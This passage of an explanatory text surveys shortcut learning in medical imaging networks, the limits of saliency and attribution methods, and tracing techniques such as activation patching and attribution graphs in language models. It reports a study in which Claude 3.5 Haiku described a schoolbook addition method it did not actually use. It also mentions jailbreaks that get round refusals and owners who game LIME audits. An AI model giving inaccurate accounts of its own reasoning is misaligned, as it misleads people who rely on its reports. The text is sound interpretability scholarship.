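DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.70 or 0.76 on X-rays from the other dataset. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their apparent advantage over chance. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

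To find the shortcuts, they first made saliency maps, or heat maps, which often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. They also trained an image generator to make negative pictures resemble positive ones and positive pictures resemble negative ones. The generator altered the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

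They then edited pictures and ran the network again. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the positive collection. The network's outputs are log odds, like the total scores in the pneumonia model, and convert to these probabilities of COVID-19:

| Edit | Before | After |
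|---|---|---|
| Negative picture gets the positive picture's marker | −13.86 (about one in a million) | −0.01 (50%) |
| Positive picture gets the negative picture's marker | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |
| Negative picture has its shoulders moved up | −11.24 (0.001%) | −4.77 (0.8%) |

As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers, and almost none changed the output as much. The marker was therefore a cause of both outputs in the first test, but not the only one, because the positive picture still got a probability of nearly 99 per cent without its own marker. These figures describe individual pictures, so they show that the network can use markers but not how often a marker determines the result.

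Testing a network at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals they have never seen. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network that relies on it will keep its score without recognising the disease. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the half of the performance that remained at the new hospital depended on shortcuts.

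The networks probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave said that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", in an article by the team's own computer science department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed one of the networks, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. Better data removes some of the shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, used networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. These networks found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had compiled, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was a source of the Spanish pictures on which DeGrave and colleagues had found a large gap, so a dataset that passes tests for these two shortcuts may still contain others.

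### Shortcuts in newer networks

Newer networks train on many more pictures than those of 2018 and 2020, often together with radiologists' written reports, but some shortcuts remain. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an editor that adds one disease to a real X-ray and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93 per cent of 800 edited pictures realistic. The researchers then compared the outputs of four existing models before and after each edit. In all four, adding one disease also changed the predictions for others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

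Some of that rise could be correct, because the editor also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50 per cent of cases for most diseases. But a larger heart can't easily explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues suspect that the models recognise generally sicker people and raise every prediction for them. Training a network on edited pictures along with real ones mostly corrected this, though the network then tended to miss a second disease when one was already present. It was also less accurate than Ark+ on Spanish hospital pictures, despite Ark+'s known shortcut, with an AUC of 0.675 against 0.877 for pneumonia.

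A network can also take a shortcut when detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by relying on the drain that doctors often insert to treat it. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on pictures with drains and 0.770 on those without. They tested MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and reports, by fitting simple classifiers to its internal layers. The gap was much smaller, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, they checked five pictures labelled as having no drain and found drains in three, so labelling errors may make the gap look smaller than it is.

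Researchers are trying to automate the search for such shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a system that splits an X-ray network's internal activity into 12,288 features, keeps the 120 that best separate X-rays with and without pneumothorax, and has a language model judge which are not real evidence of the disease. A shortcut can be removed with little loss of accuracy. The 2026 review reports work by Zhang on a model for tissue images, in which the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579 while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But the review warns that hospitals also differ in how sick their patients are, so removing every trace of the hospital may discard useful medical information.

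Researchers still have no good account of how the shortcuts work inside the networks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the existence of the shortcuts as established, but not their mechanism. Experiments that change a network's internal values could help to find it, but most people who want to explain a prediction from a medical image still use heat maps and other methods that score the inputs.

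### Gradients, local models and Shapley values

The main post-hoc methods all give each input an attribution, but they calculate it differently.

**Gradient heat maps** use the gradient of the output S for each pixel, ∂S/∂x, which can be zero even when an input matters. Integrated gradients avoids that by starting from a reference picture x̄, such as a black one, and adding up the gradients along the way to the real picture x:

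attribution = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages this over many reference pictures.

**LIME** makes altered copies of a case, for example by blanking out patches of an image, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, which serves as a simple local stand-in for the model. If z lists which patches a copy keeps and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

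Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (c + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

**SHAP** approximates Shapley values. For input i, the average over all orders of adding the inputs is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs through every group of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have reference values.

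Suppose an invented network flags an X-ray if it contains a certain hospital's marker (input 1) or a shadow on the lung (input 2), and this picture has both. Then v(∅) = 0, while v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}) are all 1. With two inputs, each factor in front of a difference is ½, so

φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1,2}) − v({2})] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and φ₂ is the same. For the gradient methods, suppose the output rises smoothly as x₁ + x₂ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The other methods then give these scores:

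| Method | Marker | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from a picture with neither | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, all four combinations count equally | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, weights of 1 for the original, ½ with one input removed and 1/10 with both removed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

Every number in the table is calculated correctly, but as with the loan applicant, a reader can't tell from them that either input was enough on its own for the network to flag the patient. A radiologist would need to know that, because the network would also flag a healthy patient with the marker.

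### Heat maps from a network with random weights

A heat map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its learning should change completely. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. Its map should look different from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

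Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. The maps from the two failed methods barely changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

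The signs of the integrated gradients scores changed almost as soon as the randomisation began, but a bird in the picture remained visible in the map after several layers had become random. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the picture and the reference, so the bird's shape appears in the map whatever the network does. Someone judging the map by eye could easily accept it as an explanation.

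Defenders of heat maps reply that the results of these tests depend on the pictures used. When an image contains one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced maps visibly different from those of a random network. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) also reports that every method it compared passed the test when all the weights were randomised, though on a small network and synthetic pictures.

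The reply is a good argument against rejecting a method because of a single test, but it doesn't help much with X-rays. A doctor already knows that the lungs are in the picture and needs to know which details in them affected the prediction.

People can also manipulate explanations. Adebayo and colleagues mention two early studies that did this with heat maps, and Karimi lists six more on explanations that can be manipulated. LIME is vulnerable because it queries the model with blanked-out pictures that no scanner produces. A dishonest owner could add a check that recognises these pictures and gives them harmless outputs. LIME would then describe the harmless behaviour, while real patients' X-rays got different outputs. An auditor can make this harder by testing the model with realistic edits, such as a swapped marker.

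### One attribution for two opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, and SHAP and integrated gradients have both:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the reference cases.
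- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

Completeness can make attributions misleading even when a model has only one input. Suppose a reference patient has x = 0, a real patient has x = 1, and there are two invented risk models. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both models give 0 for the reference patient and 1 for the real one. Completeness requires the attribution to equal that difference, so it is 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x raises the real patient's risk under A and lowers it under B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising or lowering x would reduce the risk.

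Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens for any model class rich enough to contain such bends, which includes ordinary neural networks. They treat an attribution as evidence for deciding between two hypotheses, for example that raising an input raises the output or that it lowers the output. Their theorem implies that no way of reading a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing, which can be right half the time under each hypothesis. A positive score doesn't mean that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input is irrelevant.

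Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results. DeGrave and colleagues wrote that methods like theirs are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. That claim is too strong if "important" means that changing the pixel would change the output. Their conclusions about markers and shoulders still hold because the team confirmed them by editing the images.

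The theorem is about the worst case. It proves that attributions will mislead the reader for some models, but not necessarily for a particular X-ray network. For linear models, they are reliable. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to specially built examples. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the relevant changes, which can work better than a sophisticated attribution.

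Another reply is to score groups of inputs instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when inputs are correlated, individual scores fail even for very simple functions, but scores for groups can succeed. This suits images, where a marker or a rib is a group of pixels, though a person or an algorithm still has to choose the groups well.

Correlated inputs also make rankings of importance unstable. If two inputs carry the same information, one network may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one mostly on the second. Any single ranking must then be wrong about one of the networks, unless it leaves the two inputs tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this as a theorem, and a computer has checked the proof. The effect also appears in practice. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical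 activity), compared accurate networks that differed only in their random starting values. The correlation between their heat maps averaged just 0.52. Each map may be right about its own network, but then no single map shows which part of the recording matters for the disease.

The best argument for these methods is that they have helped find problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits using explanations have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the Allen School that a network may appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many images. His team used heat maps to make a short list of things to test. An auditor can tolerate some false leads because each one is tested by experiment, but a doctor with one patient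 and one map usually has no way to do this.

### What a bright patch over the lung leaves out

Heat maps are most useful when they highlight something that shouldn't matter, such as a metal marker. A bright patch over the lung is harder to interpret, because the network might be responding to fluid, the size of the lung, or the scanner's settings. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network that relied on the COVIDx shortcuts could produce a map that looks medically sensible. The same is true of the NIH pictures, where most regions were enough to identify the hospital.

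*Signal or noise?* gives an example from cardiology, where a map may highlight the T-wave, a bump in the recording that follows each heartbeat. The map looks the same whether the network is using the wave's height, its shape or the time between it and an earlier part of the beat, though these mean different things to a cardiologist.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, add that even a relevant highlight gives a doctor little reason to accept a result. If a network classifies a patient as high-risk and highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who has already looked there and disagrees learns nothing that could settle the disagreement. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining how a judgement came about from justifying it. The doctor needs a justification, but a list of important pixels only helps explain how the network reached its result.

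One alternative is to explain outputs with named concepts, such as "fluid" or "enlarged heart". But a network may report a concept without using it. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, give the example of a bird classifier that reports red plumage for every cardinal when its prediction depends on the crest. They train networks so that the reported concepts account for the output and absent concepts have no effect on it. Their tests cover birds, a driving game and simulated aircraft. In each, people had to choose and label the concepts in advance, so the explanations can't identify a shortcut that nobody included.

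### Features that predict and features that change the outcome

Even a perfect account of what a network uses may mislead someone who wants to know about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) discusses suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose one measurement equals the signs of disease plus scanner noise, and a second measures only the noise. The best prediction subtracts the second from the first. SHAP, LIME and gradient methods will all correctly give the noise an importance score, since the model uses it. A doctor could easily conclude from that score that the noise is related to the disease.

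Flaxman and colleagues draw a related distinction between predictive and causal attribution. Predictive attribution, such as SHAP, measures how much a feature helps a model to predict. Causal attribution measures how much the outcome would change if someone changed the feature in the world:

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = 1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y

Each feature is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome Y. They compare the two kinds of attribution on five small patterns of cause and effect. The medical examples here are invented:

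| Feature's place in the pattern | Example | Helps prediction | Changing it changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | A blocked artery, for a heart attack | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier cause that acts only through another recorded feature | Smoking, when the model also has the lung damage it causes | Hardly | Yes |
| Effect of the outcome | Fever, for an infection | Yes | No |
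| Joint effect of the outcome and something else | Hospital admission, for pneumonia | Yes | No |
| Shares a cause with the outcome, and the model has that cause | Yellow fingers, for lung cancer, when the model has smoking | Hardly | No |

The second row matters most to anyone planning treatment or prevention, because a feature with almost no predictive score can be the one worth changing. The causal column is much harder to fill in. When several causal patterns fit the data equally well, their tool averages them, with weights that depend on the assumptions built into its training.

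The kind of attribution a person needs depends on the decision. A hospital choosing whom to send home needs to know the effects of its choice, as the asthma case showed. A radiologist making a diagnosis mostly looks for effects of the disease. A shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause, and a diagnostic network should use it. The hospital marker also doesn't cause pneumonia, but it is a bad clue because its link with the disease disappears at the next hospital.

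A network may also recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Almost every hospital uses these drains, so the network may pass every test on images from other hospitals. But a patient has a drain only after a doctor has found the problem. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department such a network could miss patients whose collapsed lung nobody has treated yet.

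## Following one answer through a language model

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-ray pictures and ran their network again on the edited versions, and found that a metal marker influenced the network. Researchers who study language models make similar edits to the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer. This lets them test which intermediate steps led to an answer, as well as which words in the question mattered.

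A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token and updates it using that list and those of earlier tokens. At the end, the model turns the last token's list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. To produce a sentence, the software chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a full account of a paragraph would need a separate trace for each token.

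### Copying a value from one run into another

The basic technique is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. The most likely next word is "Paris".
2. Run it on a similar prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The most likely next word is "Rome".
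3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the rest of the computation continue as usual.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation carried information that makes the difference between the two answers. Researchers usually measure the change with the gap between the two logits, D = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and calculate how much of it the patch restores:

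share restored = (D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Colosseum | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Colosseum with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The patch restores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75 per cent of the gap. "Paris" is now e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "Rome", although the prompt still mentions only the Colosseum.

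In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) present a browser tool for such experiments. In one example, they copied the activation for the token "Tower" at layer 20 into the Colosseum run, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". But when they converted that activation directly into words, the top result was "France", and "Paris" came third. The patch shows that the activation affects the answer, but not whether it represents a city, a country or something else.

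The direction of copying also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose two parts of the network carry the information about Paris. As with the lender's strict and lenient rules, the results depend on how the parts combine:

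| Test on one part alone | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run | Changes to "Paris" | Stays "Rome" |
| Copy it from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run | Stays "Paris" | No longer "Paris" |

A researcher needs the first test to find parts that can replace each other and the second to find parts that work together.

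The choice of comparison prompt can also change the result. An influential experiment on the model GPT-2 XL had added random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping it for another. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both methods. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with a swapped name. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it never encounters in normal use, and they recommend realistic swaps. They also tested the attention heads of GPT-2-small one at a time on completing a sentence about Mary and John. When they measured the effects by the logit gap, both methods detected only one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer.

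Researchers also choose which prompts to include. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps only pairs of prompts where the first two runs differ by more than 0.5 and the model favours the correct answer in the first. This avoids dividing by almost zero in the formula, but it means the results describe only cases the model handles well.

### Matching the network to a simple causal model

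Patching shows where something matters, but an explanation must also say what the network does there. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a much simpler causal model that a researcher proposes in advance. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. The method is one way to group small steps, as Karimi calls for.

Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher might propose this causal model:

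city → state → capital

To test it, the researcher looks for activations that might hold the state and replaces them with activations from a prompt about Oakland, which is in California. The simple model predicts that the answer will become Sacramento. If the network also produces "Sacramento", they agree on this swap. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of swaps on which they produce the same output, so agreement on 170 of 200 swaps gives 85 per cent. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network only at 100 per cent, and an approximate one below that.

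The score means little without the list of swaps. Dallas and Houston are both in Texas, so replacing Dallas with Houston leaves the correct answer at Austin, and a swap of irrelevant activations would also count as agreement. If half of the 200 swaps were like this, a researcher who had chosen completely the wrong activations could still score 50 per cent.

A network may also spread information about the state across many neurons that carry other information. Researchers can then transform the activations into new coordinates, swap one coordinate and transform them back. This lets them find variables that no single neuron holds. But the more ways there are to choose the coordinates, the easier it is to find a match.

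### A substitute model and a graph for one prompt

Causal abstraction needs a hypothesis to test, and people may not guess how a network does something. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that produces hypotheses from the network itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows some of the steps between one prompt and the model's next token.

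The first step is to build a substitute model. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a large set of artificial units, called features, to reproduce the output of the network's neurons while keeping as few features active as possible. In simplified form, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

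The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. A person labels a feature by reading texts on which it is active. A feature that responds to Texan cities, laws and politicians might get the label "Texas".

The substitute only approximates the original model. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded very easy predictions and those the original got wrong. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

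To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that exactly make up the difference between the substitute model and the original. They also reuse the original run's attention pattern, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. These changes guarantee that the substitute gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

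The next step is to draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. A link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the "Texas" feature's input.

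Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the links into each node to add up to 1, ignoring minus signs, and multiply the links along each path to the output. A path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. They add up the paths from each node and remove the nodes with the least influence. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of important inputs that the remaining features account for:

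| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, the researchers group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model. The test matters most because the earlier steps describe the substitute model rather than the original.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence, and the graph suggests that both kinds of process contribute. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

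Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Haiku itself:

| Change inside the model | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Sacramento |

The last result is the strongest evidence that the model uses a representation of the state. A similar replacement in Yavuz's small model barely changed its answers about capitals, but here the answer changed to the one the two-step account predicts.

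However, the researchers suppressed a feature by pushing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than switching it off. The results therefore show that the intermediate step can control the answer, but not how much it normally contributes compared with the shortcut.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 was less predictable. Haiku reaches 95 through parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". Another computes the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

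Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The final 8 is what one would expect if the model had added 9 to itself in the last column. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic. It was active when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960. The correct year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They had found a mechanism that Haiku uses in quite different texts, which is better evidence than a graph that fits a single sum.

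When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process. A model can therefore give a correct answer and a sensible explanation but have used a different method, though we can't tell from one sum how often this happens.

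### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, but checking it takes longer.

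Some graphs leave out the most important step. Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traces the choice to a feature that responds to text following "(B)", but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on the attention pattern, which the method takes from the original run without explaining it. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the scrambled words because nearly all the nodes on them were error nodes.

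The graphs also show only active features, but an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If its output includes a made-up fact about someone with a familiar name, part of the explanation may be that these features were inactive, which a standard graph doesn't show.

The interventions provide real but limited support for the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. But after a change, the substitute's responses differed more from the original's in later layers. In the case studies, the researchers also kept attention fixed and usually reported the layers where an intervention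 had the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group of features matters without confirming every link in the graph.

The researchers' labels for features can also be wrong. They could check the features for addition on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had misread several when looking only at examples of text. For instance, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. Mistakes about a concept such as "harmful request" are harder to find because nobody can list every possible case.

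In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and had it suggest one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts. But for a man with symptoms of heart failure, the graph didn't make clear why the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers caution that the tools aren't good enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

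Other groups have since adopted the method. Anthropic released tracing software for models with public weights, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, lists later work on attention and new kinds of substitute model.

Making the tools easier to use doesn't necessarily make the results easier to understand. In a study of 61 people without a research background in machine learning, Lincroft and colleagues detected no difference in what people learned from PatchLens and from a tool that teaches how language models are built. In an earlier workshop on reading a model's intermediate layers, nine of the ten philosophy students who finished found something that looked interesting, but they struggled to draw general conclusions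 from it.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Even a perfect test result may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem of identifiability in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network learned the parity task with two inputs, a and b. There are many ways to compute it from simpler steps. One is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a":

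| a | b | a or b | both | a without b | b without a | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two recipes always give the same answer but use different intermediate values, so they are different explanations of how the network works.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task alone. In a network with just two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, there were 535.8 consistent interpretations of what the neurons in a circuit compute, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched them when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 matches with a perfect interchange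 score, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

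These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently. But Yavuz's experiments suggest that language models share at least part of the problem, since separate groups of neurons in small ones could each change the same answer. A perfect score on one test is therefore not enough to single out one explanation, though further tests can eliminate some.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change an answer may need only one intervention that works. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where two formulations of mechanics can describe the world differently but make the same predictions. For someone denied a loan, several explanations may be harmless if they all show that a missed payment counted. But the choice between them matters a great deal if one involves the applicant's nationality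 and another doesn't.

### What evidence about a refusal supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support, and use Pearl's three levels to show where this happens. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its training:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
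|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Someone can read off refusal from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
| For one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in this run | The same change will work on other prompts |

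The first kind of evidence can mislead because the layer may carry information that the model uses elsewhere. The second shows a real effect, but a change that increases refusals might also make the model generally more cautious or less able to understand the request. The third comes closest to what someone investigating a particular incident wants to know, but it provides no evidence about the next incident.

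Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how common overstatement is. They compared what each method can show with the usual meaning of the words in the claim. For example, a paper might report that changing some components affects an answer and then call them "the circuit", which suggests there is no other circuit. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent had wording that could imply more than the evidence supported. The figure falls to 47 per cent if we allow for conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

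These percentages are rough. A language model first classified the claims, and seven models (including the first) then repeated the work with only moderate agreement. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and corrected 16 per cent of them. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. A judge or regulator reading the abstract may not know, as many specialists do, that "the circuit" means "the circuit we found".

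### Certifying a result and judging it by its use

Some of these problems have a statistical remedy. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state in advance which prompts and interventions a score is about, and then to report how uncertain it is. If they fix the number of tests n beforehand and draw them at random, a score between 0 and 1 will be within ε of its true average with probability 1 − δ when

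n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 per cent confidence and a margin of two percentage points, this requires 4,612 tests. A margin of five points requires only 738.

Researchers often check results as they go and stop when the results look good, which invalidates the ordinary guarantee. Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid however often someone looks, and a version that needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Researchers can also test suspected failures more heavily if they weight the results to correct for it. If a type of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated population but 50 per cent of the tests, each of those tests gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. In trials on GPT-2-small and a network that reads digits, the method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

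This is clearly better than reporting one number from a convenient sample. But it certifies only the explanation's score and doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits. Both of the recipes that Méloux and colleagues matched to their parity network would pass, because both have perfect scores.

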